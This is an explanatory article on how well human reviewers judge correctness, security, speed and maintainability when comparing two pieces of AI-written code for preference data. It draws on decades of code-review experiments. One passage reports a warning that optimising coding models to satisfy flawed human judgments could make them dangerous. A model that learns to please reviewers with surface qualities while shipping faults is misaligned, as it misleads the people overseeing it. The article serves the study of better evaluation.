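# Which code qualities reviewers can judge in brief side-by-side comparisons

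## What a side-by-side code comparison is and how it trains a model

In a side-by-side code comparison, a reviewer sees two pieces of code written for the same request and picks the better one. The reviewer may be a paid annotator, a visitor to a website or a programmer at work. AI companies and researchers use these choices, called preference data, to rank coding models and train new ones. People commonly compare chat assistants' prose answers the same way, but code is harder to judge by eye because many of its faults appear only when it runs or when someone has to change it later.

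Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the last few items of a list, where the number of items can be zero or more. One model writes this:

```python
def last_items(items, count):
    """Return the last `count` items of a list."""
    return items[-count:]
```

Another model writes this:

```python
def last(l, n):
    k = len(l) - n
    if k < 0: k = 0
    return l[k:]
```

The function `last_items` is tidier, with clear names and a line of documentation, but it is wrong for one input. When asked for the last zero items, it returns the whole list instead of an empty one, because minus zero is zero and Python starts from the beginning of the list. The function `last` correctly returns an empty list.

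In two or three minutes, a reviewer would almost certainly notice the names and the documentation, and might notice the zero case if they thought of it. The two functions give identical results for any other count that the request allows.

### Who makes the comparisons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's open dataset for training chat models, which includes 8,857 coding comparisons by paid annotators. A vendor recruited annotators with work experience in software engineering. Three to five of them independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and they could also mark both answers as invalid. Each wrote a sentence or two to justify the judgment. The guidelines told them to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles. They could search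 the web but could not consult a language model. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 developers doing a similar task took an average of 7.8 minutes per pair.

Voting sites rely on volunteers. Arena, a company that publishes leaderboards of AI models, runs one named Code Arena. A visitor requests an app, such as a markdown editor with dark mode, and two unnamed models each build a working web version. The visitor tries both and votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,858 of these votes, limited to cases in which the user spent between one and ten minutes with the two apps. BigCodeArena, an academic counterpart, runs code in a wider range of languages and lets users edit it before they vote. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025, *BigCodeArena*) built it because people often cannot tell which of two long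 programs is better just by reading them, but seeing the programs run can make the answer obvious.

Programmers also vote without leaving their editor. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an extension that shows two suggested completions, one above the other in random order. The programmer votes by pressing Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. In three months, the extension collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, and the median time from seeing the suggestions to voting was seven seconds. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) applied the same idea to coding agents, which carry out whole tasks. Two agents whose identities are hidden work on the programmer's own codebase, and the programmer picks one. According to Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), the chosen response replaced the other and became the basis for the next step. Cognition stopped updating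 that leaderboard after 30 June 2026.

Labels from these settings look the same in a dataset but can rest on very different evidence. Someone who presses Tab has read the code for only a few seconds, but knows the surrounding code and has to keep working with the result. Code Arena voters may spend a few minutes clicking without ever looking at the source.

### The qualities that a reviewer might judge

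| Quality | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Whether the code does what the user asked on every input it should handle | `last_items` returns the whole list for a count of zero |
| Security | How well the code withstands deliberate misuse | A check that a file path begins with "/safedir" also admits "/safedir_old" |
| Speed | How long the code takes to run, above all on large inputs | Finding duplicates among 10,000 items by comparing every pair takes about 50 million comparisons; a lookup table needs about 10,000 lookups |
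| Maintainability | How easily and safely other people can change the code later | A tax rate appears in twelve places instead of in one named constant |
| Readability | How easy the code is to read, as readers rate it | One dense line does the work of four simple ones |
| Style | Naming, layout, comments and conventions that do not alter what the code does | Indentation uses two spaces or four |

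*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows ChatGPT making this security mistake when a user asked for a function that opens files only inside one directory. The code looks reasonable and works on every path that isn't chosen to get around the restriction.

Researchers divide code quality into different categories. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) separates memory use from speed but treats readability and maintainability as one quality. The instructions for a model judge in *CriterAlign* (2026) describe maintainability as "code structure, modularity, extensibility, best practices". It helps to label readability and maintainability separately, because a reader can report at once whether code was easy to read, whereas maintainability concerns future changes. Style also differs from readability, because it is a property of the text that one can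 often count, such as the share of lines that are comments, and it may or may not make the code easier to read.

### From choices to a score

To turn choices into something a training program can use, researchers usually assume that every piece of code has a hidden score and that reviewers tend to choose the higher one. The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

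P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P is the probability that a reviewer picks A over B, rA and rB are the scores of the two pieces of code, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, P is 73%; if it is 2 higher, P is 88%; and if it is 1 lower, P is 27%. P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

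Leaderboards use the formula with one score per coding model. In a reward model, a neural network takes the request and one piece of code and outputs the score as a single number. During training, the network scores both pieces of code in a pair, and the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability for the reviewer's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.13 if the chosen code leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. The adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability, so the pairs that the network gets badly wrong change it most.

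This procedure fits scores to reviewers' votes, not to the quality of the code. Suppose 70% of reviewers pick the tidy but faulty `last_items` over the correct `last`. The best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 in favour of `last_items`, which predicts the 70% vote share exactly.

The coding model then writes answers to thousands of new requests, and the reward model scores them in place of the reviewers, without anyone reading them. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the coding model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. McAleese and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, say that people's ability to evaluate outputs correctly fundamentally limits this kind of training. They warn that strongly optimising models to satisfy systematically flawed human judgment could make them dangerous.

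*Interaction-as-a-Judge* fitted two reward models to 20,160 votes on web apps. One took only the source code as input, and the other took only recordings of a program clicking through the finished app. Each agreed with held-out votes about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when each was used to train a coding model, the model trained on source-code scores produced apps that failed to build 18.7% of the time, against 11.5% for the model trained on recording scores. The second model also wrote 35.7% less code. Both training runs included an explicit penalty for failed builds. A reward model's accuracy at predicting votes is therefore a poor guide to how it will change the coding model it trains.

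Reward models are still a minority method for code. Paul and colleagues note that developers mostly train coding models on execution signals, such as whether the program passes its tests. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) recommends using human preferences to capture readability, clarity and idiomatic style, which those signals miss.

### Several qualities in one bit

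A plain vote for A or B carries one bit of information. Arena asks its voters to weigh functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design, taste and aesthetics, but it stores only the winner. A vote for `last_items` is recorded the same way whether the voter valued the names and never considered zero or saw the fault and thought it trivial.

Votes can even reflect qualities outside the code, such as response speed. Most comparison sites withhold the faster answer until both are ready, but Cognition deliberately let users vote as soon as the first agent finished. Its *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, based on 40,000 votes from a single week, ranked Gemini 3 Flash above Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 above GPT-5.2. Cognition attributed these results to response speed. Speed is sensible to measure when choosing an assistant, but it would make these votes troublesome as training data,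 because a reward model given only the code would have to link a win caused by speed to something in the code.

Collecting many votes helps to some extent. From thousands of pairs that differ in many ways, a reward model can learn how much each visible feature shifts choices on average, but it cannot recover a quality that reviewers never perceived. Asking about each quality separately is the more direct remedy. BigCodeArena lets users vote on correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other aspects in addition to the overall vote, though these extra votes are optional. Naming the quality also helps when a model scores code. When Liu and colleagues removed the stated criterion from the prompt of one of their preference models, its accuracy on security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6%.

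### Three ways a vote can mislead

A missed difference is a difference between the samples that the reviewer does not notice. A reviewer who never thinks of a count of zero believes that both functions work and chooses the tidier one. Reviewers seem especially likely to miss differences in security. In a study by Liu and colleagues, developers marked 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure, although one sample in each pair had a known vulnerability.

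A reviewer makes a wrong choice when they see the difference but pick the worse sample. For example, a reviewer might try zero on paper and work out that `last` then slices the list from a position just past its end. Reading a single item at that position would crash the program, but a slice that starts there is an empty list. A reviewer who thinks the slice would crash too will vote for `last_items` with some confidence.

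A difference of taste is one that reviewers see correctly and value differently. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, isolated it about as cleanly as one could hope. They built 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in one respect, such as the amount of commenting, and told 73 experts what that respect was. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Their ratings differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 for comments. People choosing among the six numbers purely at random would differ by 1.94. On one pair, two versions of a Fibonacci function that differ only in comments, the ratings were 5, 1 and 1. (The code itself crashes on an input of zero, with or without comments.)

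More voters will give a better estimate of average taste, but they won't help with a fault that nearly everyone overlooks. Filtering by agreement can even make that problem worse. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed an important aspect. This removes many disputes over taste but keeps every pair on which all the annotators missed the same bug, since they agree.

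### Reviewing and comparing

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI coding models existed. In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase, and one or more colleagues read it, comment on it, and approve it or ask for revisions. Researchers have studied the practice for decades, including which defects reviewers find and which they miss. This research is the largest body of evidence on what people can tell from reading someone else's code, so it is relevant to any labelling scheme that relies on reading.

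Code review and side-by-side comparison do not match exactly, though. A code reviewer examines one change, usually knows the project, sees the altered lines marked against the old ones, and can ask the author what a line is for. Someone making a comparison sees two complete answers that may have few lines in common, often with no surrounding project and no author to ask. A reviewer can also name a fault in a comment, whereas a vote only ranks the answers and so can't record a bug that both contain. Comparing suggestions inside an editor falls somewhere between the two, particularly when the programmer asks for an edit and sees two marked-up versions of existing code, as in Arena's account of Copilot Arena.

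It is not obvious whether comparing two answers is easier than judging one. Cognition argues that people are much better at spotting differences between two outputs than at evaluating one, and McAleese and colleagues found ratings more consistent within a comparison than across separate items. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and a second answer roughly doubles the reading. Time probably matters more than format. The contractors in the OpenAI study could run the code and spent a median of about fifty minutes criticising a single answer, yet they still overlooked many of the planted bugs. Reviewers who choose between two completions in seven seconds are unlikely to catch more.

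## What code review finds and what it misses

The best-known figure for how much reviewers catch is 82% of defects, and it comes from a procedure far stricter than most reviews today. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes this IBM procedure, called an inspection. About four people take part: a moderator (preferably from another project), the program's designer, its programmer and a tester. Each first studies the material alone, with a checklist of common errors. They then meet for at most two hours at a time, and one of them explains the logic aloud, branch by branch, while the others look for errors. They record the errors but don't discuss how to fix them. The checklists exist because Fagan thought people had to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively.

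The 82% comes from a single COBOL program of 4,439 statements, written in 1975 by two programmers at the insurer Aetna. Fagan counted as an error anything that makes a program malfunction or fall short of its specification. The inspectors found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, and unit testing, which runs the parts of a program separately, found another 8 per 1,000. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspectors had caught 38 of every 46 errors found.

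That figure overstates how well code reading finds errors. It combines two inspections, and the first took place before any code existed, so some of the 38 were design errors. It also leaves out any error that no test triggered and no user noticed in six months, so the true rate may be lower. In a case from IBM's own systems programming, the two inspections together caught about two thirds of the errors reported during development, and Fagan points out that each inspection alone caught a smaller share. The work was also slow. At the speeds Fagan gives for the Aetna program, inspecting just the code took about six hours of preparation and eight hours of meetings.

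### What reviewers point out

Fagan's definition of an error excludes most complaints about names, comments or structure. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, defined a defect much more broadly, as anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality. Mäntylä sat in on nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software in C and C++, and recorded 388 defects. Student groups found another 371 in 23 reviews of short Java classes.

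The researchers then sorted the defects into two kinds. Functional defects could make the program fail when it runs. "Evolvability" defects make the code harder to understand or change, or break a coding standard, so they include problems with maintainability, readability and style. About 75% of all findings were evolvability defects, which did not affect the software's visible behavior. Functional defects made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students, and the rest were false alarms. The researchers counted unclear cases as functional, so they may have slightly overstated the functional share.

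Most of the 75% is substantive. At the company, 55% of the evolvability defects concerned structure, such as functionality that belonged in another module. Roughly a third concerned documentation, which includes names, and only about a tenth concerned layout.

In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied what programmers altered during review, since a reviewer's comment doesn't always lead to a change. They considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review code and found only two that consistently reviewed every change: ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. They classified over 1,400 alterations. Between 69% and 81% concerned maintainability, depending on the sample, and edits to code comments were the most common type. Programmers made 10–22% of the alterations without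 a written request from a reviewer. In GROMACS, programmers and reviewers agreed to drop about a third of the reviewers' suggestions.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, where reviewers comment on changes through a shared tool and seldom meet. In both groups, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers also classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 78 (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) were about improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused lines. Of the comments about defects, 65 concerned logical errors, mostly small ones such as a wrong condition or an overlooked corner case, and 5 concerned security. One senior developer described seeing reviewers comment on formatting but miss security problems.

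The Microsoft sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out every remark that nobody answered. It is unclear in which direction this biases the result. Still, reviewers at Microsoft did find some faults of the same type as the zero case in `last_items`.

### Why the make-up of findings is not a detection rate

It is tempting to conclude from the 75% that reviewers are about three times better at spotting maintainability problems than at spotting bugs. But the number of findings of each kind depends on how many such problems the code contained as well as on how good the reviewers were:

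maintainability findings / functional findings = (M × m) / (F × f)

Here M and F are the numbers of maintainability problems and functional defects present, and m and f are the shares of each that reviewers find. Suppose a set of reviews produces 75 maintainability findings and 25 functional ones. Any of these situations would give that result:

| Maintainability problems present | Functional defects present | Detection rate, maintainability | Detection rate, functional |
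|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 30 | 10% | 83% |
| 150 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 250 | 75% | 10% |

In the first row, reviewers catch nearly every bug and overlook most maintainability problems. In the last row, they do the opposite. Someone who has only the list of findings can't tell which of the two cases produced it.

Bugs may have been scarce in the code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, because the people who wrote it had already tested it. In an earlier dataset, where the code had passed only a minimal set of tests, functional defects made up a larger share of what reviewers found, and Mäntylä and Lassenius think the lighter testing probably explains this. Maintainability problems are even harder to count, because no test reveals them and reviewers may disagree about what counts as one.

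The same mistake is easy to make with preference data. If most annotators justify their choices by citing comments and naming, they may be unable to see bugs, or few of the pairs may have differed in correctness. Measuring a detection rate requires code with known faults.

### Detection rates when the faults are known

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, which contained a total of 34 known faults. Most were mistakes that programmers had made, and the researchers planted others. The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors. Each worked on three programs, using a different technique on each.

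For code reading, participants worked out what each small part of the program computed, combined these into a description of the whole program and compared it with the specification. They could not run anything. For functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked its output. For structural testing, they read the source and wrote tests to execute every statement. Only then did they see the specification, which they used to check the results.

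On average, participants found 50% of the faults in a program and spent 3.3 hours on it. Individual results ranged from none of the faults to all of them. This table gives the average share found with each technique:

| Faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Control (the program takes a wrong path) | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Interface (code wrongly uses or assumes something outside its own module) | 47% | 31% | 25% |

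The professionals found the most faults by reading, 5.1 per program against 4.5 with functional testing and 3.3 with structural testing, even though they were most used to functional testing and the programs had no comments. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well, and in the other the three techniques did not differ reliably. Across this experiment and four others, Mäntylä and Lassenius saw no consistent difference between review and testing in how many functional defects people found. They suggest that review is therefore superior, because it also finds maintainability problems, but they admit that nobody has shown that their 75% figure would hold in those experiments.

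Reading can therefore work about as well as testing, at least on small programs, when people have hours to do it and a method that makes them work out what the code computes. But the testers in this comparison were working in the 1980s and made up their tests on the spot. A thorough test suite prepared in advance would be harder to match.

The professionals overestimated how many faults they had found: they estimated 75%, but had found 50%. Their estimates correlated with their actual results after code reading (0.79) but not after functional testing. Testers also missed faults that were visible in the program's output. Their inputs exposed 68% of the faults, and they reported only 70% of those.

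Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a large project, so researchers studying everyday review look at bugs that people report after release. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of 327 studies by Yang, Gao and colleagues, cites a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones, though the two groups may differ in other ways. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and added data from Google's Chrome browser. They tested whether details of the review process, such as the number of reviewers or the length of the discussion, help explain how many bugs surface later. Statistical models that ignored these details fitted the data as well or better. The size of a component, its earlier defects and who had written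 it mattered more.

This suggests that a long discussion or an extra reviewer is a poor guide to whether the bugs are gone. It doesn't show that review is useless, because Chrome requires a review of every change, so there is no unreviewed code for comparison.

### Why a confusing name is easier to see than a logic error

The following function should report whether a list contains any value more than once:

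```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i, len(xs)):
            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

A reader can object to the name `xs` without knowing what the function does. To find the logic error, the reader has to trace the code with a sample list, such as [4, 7]. Both `i` and `j` start at 0, so the function first compares the 4 with itself and returns True, although the list has no duplicates. It returns True for every non-empty list. The inner loop should start at `i + 1`.

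The function's text doesn't include the list [4, 7] or the values of `i` and `j` at that moment, so the reader has to supply them and also know from the request that the right answer is False. Running one test with [4, 7] would expose the error without the reader having to trace the code, but a test with [4, 4] would not, because True is the right answer for that list.

This error is fairly easy to find, since any non-empty list without duplicates reveals it. The error in `last_items` is harder to find because it occurs only when the count is zero, and a reader who traces the function with a count of three will conclude that it works. The number of cases to check also grows quickly as a program branches. Ten independent `if` statements in a row create 1,024 possible paths, while a reader looking for ten badly chosen names has only ten things to find. Basili and Selby's results are consistent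 with this. Code readers found 43% of control faults, which send a program down a wrong path for some inputs, while functional testers found 67%.

Microsoft's programmers gave a similar explanation when Bacchelli and Bird asked them how well they needed to understand a change for each purpose of review. They said that finding defects required the most understanding, much more than improving the code. Of 873 respondents, 798 said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 716 said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. Several described that feedback as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects, while outsiders tend to comment on names and style. Bacchelli and Bird attribute the small number of defect comments mostly to this lack of understanding, though they can't prove it from their counts because they don't know how many defects the changes contained. Their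 explanation is worrying for anyone who collects preference data, because paid annotators are nearly always outsiders to the code.

Careful readers can miss even an easily visible fault. One of the 34 faults in Basili and Selby's programs was a spelling mistake in an error message, which read "word to long". Only about one in six of the code readers who worked on that program reported it. They were comparing the program's behaviour with a specification, so they may not have been looking for spelling mistakes, or may not have thought one worth reporting. Instructions probably affect what annotators notice similarly, and Nvidia told its annotators to consider comments and coding style.

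## How reading time, code length and order limit a reviewer

Basili and Selby's participants spent hours on each short program and still missed half of its faults, whereas people who compare two AI-written answers usually spend minutes or seconds. The designer of a comparison can choose how much code to show, how long to allow and what the reviewer sees first. Experiments on code review give some idea of how much these choices limit the reviewer.

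### How fast people can read and still find defects

A common rule is to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested it on two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs. The records came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers review their own programs and log their time and defects. Reading speed significantly affected the share of defects that programmers removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews caught more than half of the defects, but careful readers who knew the code well still missed a large share.

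A study at Cisco, run by a company that sells review software, gives similar advice on weaker evidence. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines once a review covered more than 200 lines, and recommends a limit of 200 to 400. The blogger Conley adds that when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But defects found per line can fall even if reviewers catch the same share of defects, because a long change may consist mostly of moved or repetitive code, which people read quickly and which contains few defects.

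### Two answers of 80 lines

Suppose a reviewer has to compare two answers of 80 lines each. At the recommended rate, reading both takes most of an hour:

160 lines / 200 lines per hour = 0.8 hours = 48 minutes

Reviewers in real comparisons take far less. This table shows how much code they could cover at 200 lines an hour in the time they spend:

| Task | Time spent | Code covered at 200 lines an hour |
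|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two completions in Copilot Arena | 7 seconds (median) | Less than half a line |
| Voting on web apps in the Code Arena dataset | 1 to 10 minutes | 3 to 33 lines |
| Comparing two samples for Liu and colleagues | 7.8 minutes (average) | 26 lines |
| Criticising a single answer for OpenAI | About 50 minutes (median) | About 167 lines |

A reviewer can review two 13-line functions in 7.8 minutes, but would have to read about 1,230 lines an hour to finish two 80-line answers in that time.

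The 48 minutes is a rough estimate, because the rate comes from people reviewing one program at a time, not comparing two. Programmers in the Personal Software Process were reviewing their own code, and a stranger would probably need longer. But a reviewer who has worked through the first answer already understands the request and should read the second faster. At 400 lines an hour, the top of the range Conley reports as good, the pair would take 24 minutes, still three times as long as the developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent on an average pair.

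### What happens when the code gets longer

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested the effect of code length in an experiment (*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*). They asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. The researchers had planted most of the defects. They asked the developers to look only for correctness defects and set no time limit.

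| Change | Lines shown | Defects present | Share found | Average time | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 59% | 8.5 minutes | 219 |
| Large, mostly restructuring | 490 | 9 | 35% | 23.9 minutes | 1,233 |
| Large, more complex logic | 233 | 10 | 35% | 26.9 minutes | 520 |

The defects in the small change might have been easier to find, so the researchers also compared one type of defect that occurred in both the small change and the 490-line one. In the small change, a function expects a column's old position followed by its new position, but the call passes them in reverse order. Each piece of code looks correct on its own, so a reviewer has to compare the two to see the mistake. Of the 50 developers, 38 (76%) found it. The 490-line change contained two similar swaps, and 32% to 40% of the developers who reviewed it found each one.

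Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though everyone reviewed the small change first. Developers found the swaps about equally often whether the 490-line change came second or third. They did spend less time on the second large change than on the first (21 minutes against 30) and found fewer defects in it (3.0 against 3.7), although the researchers had randomised the order of the two. Annotators who label dozens of pairs in one sitting may well speed up too. Recording each pair's place in the session and the time spent on it would let the designer see when this starts.

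Line count is only a rough guide to how much work code takes to review. Developers read the 490-line change more than twice as fast as the 233-line one and found the same share of the defects. Much of the longer change was moved code, while the shorter one had more complicated logic. Baum and colleagues also cannot say whether the larger changes overloaded people or just made them try less hard. Only developers who found more defects per hour than the median could win one of the experiment's cash prizes, which may have encouraged some to hurry.

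### Working memory and time

To find some defects, like the swapped positions, a reader must remember one part of the code while reading another. Baum and colleagues tested the working memory of 45 of the developers by having them remember letters while solving sums. Developers with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that were spread over several places (a rank correlation of 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1). For defects visible in one place, the correlation was practically zero.

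Reviewing time mattered more than memory. It had a correlation of 0.35 with the number of defects found overall and 0.44 with the number of spread-out defects found. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional 15 minutes of reviewing was associated with about one more defect found, out of 22 in the three changes. Part of this association may arise because reviewers who found more defects spent more time writing them up.

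Reviewers comparing two answers must also hold one in mind while reading the other, so working memory probably matters there too, especially when the answers don't fit on the screen together. The experiment didn't test this.

Eye-tracking research suggests that reviewers often use some of the extra time to read through the whole program once before examining individual lines. In an experiment by Uwano and colleagues and a later replication by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic, both summarised in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, reviewers who spent longer on this first pass then found the defect faster. A reviewer in a hurry is likely to cut the first pass short, and may take longer to find the defect as a result. But these findings are correlations too, and better programmers may simply read differently.

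Baum and colleagues' results can't show how a strict time limit affects reviewers, because their developers chose their own pace. Someone who finishes in five minutes may have found the code easy, whereas a reviewer stopped after five minutes may have been only halfway through. A designer who wants to impose a limit should therefore test it first on code pairs with known answers, and compare the results with those of reviewers who have no limit.

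### What reviewers see first and last

Most code review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the top file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of moves between files were to the next one down.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in a review affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a Java change made up of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. Two of the files contained a planted bug. One should give a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but it checks whether the level is greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other calculates shipping costs by country and is missing a `break` statement after the British case, so the program continues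 into the default case and applies a second surcharge. Each participant saw one of these files first and the other last, in an order chosen at random.

Of the 56 people who saw the discount file first, 34 (61%) found its bug, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw it last. The paper describes this as 64% lower odds, where odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who missed it (34/22 for the first group and 18/32 for the last). The chance itself fell by about two fifths.

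Position had less effect on the missing `break`, which 52% of participants found when its file came first and 43% when it came last. That difference could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this bug is easier for a tired reader to find, because a programmer can recognise the pattern without understanding the function, whereas finding the discount bug requires comparing the code with its documentation. This seems plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish that position affects the two bugs differently.

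Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% said file order made no difference to whether they found the discount bug, so asking annotators whether order influenced them is unlikely to reveal much.

The same researchers found that later files also received fewer comments in real projects. They collected 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) from 138 Java projects on GitHub. The pattern held after they accounted for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests.

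In a larger study, *Does Order Matter?* (September 2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for an effect of file order on bugs that escape review, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five languages. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file, which they identified from words such as "fix" in the programmers' descriptions. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of files in position 30. The overall effect was tiny, with buggy files at an average position of 8.95 and other files at 8.58, a difference of 0.044 standard deviations.

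This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody assigned the files to positions at random, and only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so the effect of position is hard to separate from the effect of size. The measure of bugs is also very broad, since it labels more than half of all files as buggy. Still, Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers give each file less attention in larger pull requests. Each additional file was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment.

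If attention also fades between the first answer and the second, the order of the answers could affect the vote. For example, a reviewer comparing two equally faulty answers might have a 61% chance of spotting the fault in the one they read first and a 36% chance in the other. If they reject an answer when they see a fault only in that one, and otherwise toss a coin, the second answer would win about 62% of the votes because they examined it less closely. The real effect is probably smaller, as the second of two answers comes sooner than the last of five files, and reviewers can go back and forth. Copilot Arena randomises the order, which prevents this effect from favouring one model over another. Random ordering doesn't help reviewers find faults, so the votes remain noisier than they would be with full attention to both answers.

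### Attention to one thing can cost attention to another

Some programmers recommend reading a change's tests before its production code, the code that does the program's actual work, because tests show what the program should do. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tried this in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019) with 93 developers, who completed more than 150 reviews. They planted bugs and maintainability issues, such as misleading documentation or variable names, in two changes to an open-source Java project. Some reviewers saw the tests first and others saw the production code first, but both groups could switch between the two. A third group saw no tests.

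| | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability issues found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Developers who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests but fewer than half as many of the maintainability issues in the production code. The three groups did not differ reliably in how many production bugs they found or how long they took. It looks as if developers were willing to spend about seven minutes reviewing and spent them on whatever came first. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the two changes contained only five maintainability issues between them, and results depended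 heavily on which change a developer reviewed.

Spadini and colleagues also asked developers, in interviews and a survey, how they review tests. One respondent preferred to review them last because "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get".

Annotation guidelines might have a similar effect. If reviewers must check comments and naming first, their labels for those qualities may improve while their labels for correctness get worse, unless they also get more time. This is an inference, since Spadini and colleagues changed the order of the code, not the instructions. Guidance can help, though. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports on a University of Zurich study in which checklists made the search for errors more efficient. But anyone who adds an item to a checklist should also measure how well reviewers judge the qualities that are not on it.

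### Whether a second answer makes reading easier

All these experiments asked people to review one change at a time. Someone comparing two answers has an advantage over those reviewers, because the second answer shows another way to do the same job. For example, one version of the function `has_duplicate` might wrongly start its inner loop at `i`, while the other is identical except that it starts at `i + 1`. The reviewer then only has to decide which starting point is right, instead of searching the whole function for a mistake, and can find out by tracing the list [4, 7] through both versions. In a case like this, two minutes of comparison could achieve more than ten minutes spent on the faulty version alone.

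But the other answer might instead consist of this line:

```python
return len(set(xs)) < len(xs)
```

This code is also correct for ordinary lists of numbers. It removes the duplicates and checks whether the list got shorter. It has nothing in common with the loops, so comparing them doesn't reveal the faulty line, and the reviewer has to understand both approaches.

How similar the two answers are depends on the setting. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) counts the lines that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. The median was 5 lines for completions in an editor, 9 for requested edits to existing code and 123 for answers in a chat. At 200 lines an hour, those would take 90 seconds, just under 3 minutes and 37 minutes to read. Reading only the differences could therefore save a lot of reading in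 an editor, though 90 seconds is still about 13 times the median voting time in Copilot Arena. In a chat, the answers usually differ so much that the reviewer has to read two separate programs.

Comparing two answers also doesn't help a reviewer find a bug that both share, and it draws attention to harmless differences, such as the names `last_items` and `last`, as readily as to important ones.

The number of differing lines is therefore a better starting point than total length for setting the time for a comparison. At 200 lines an hour, each line takes 18 seconds, and a replaced line takes twice that because the reviewer has to read both versions. The reviewer also needs time to read the request and to read the shared code once. If two 80-line answers differ in 10 replaced lines, the differences take 6 minutes and the other 70 lines take 21, so reading the code takes 27 minutes instead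 of the 48 needed to read both answers in full. A reviewer who already knows the shared code, as programmers often do in their own editor, could skip most of the 21 minutes.

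## Correctness, speed and security in an experiment with known answers

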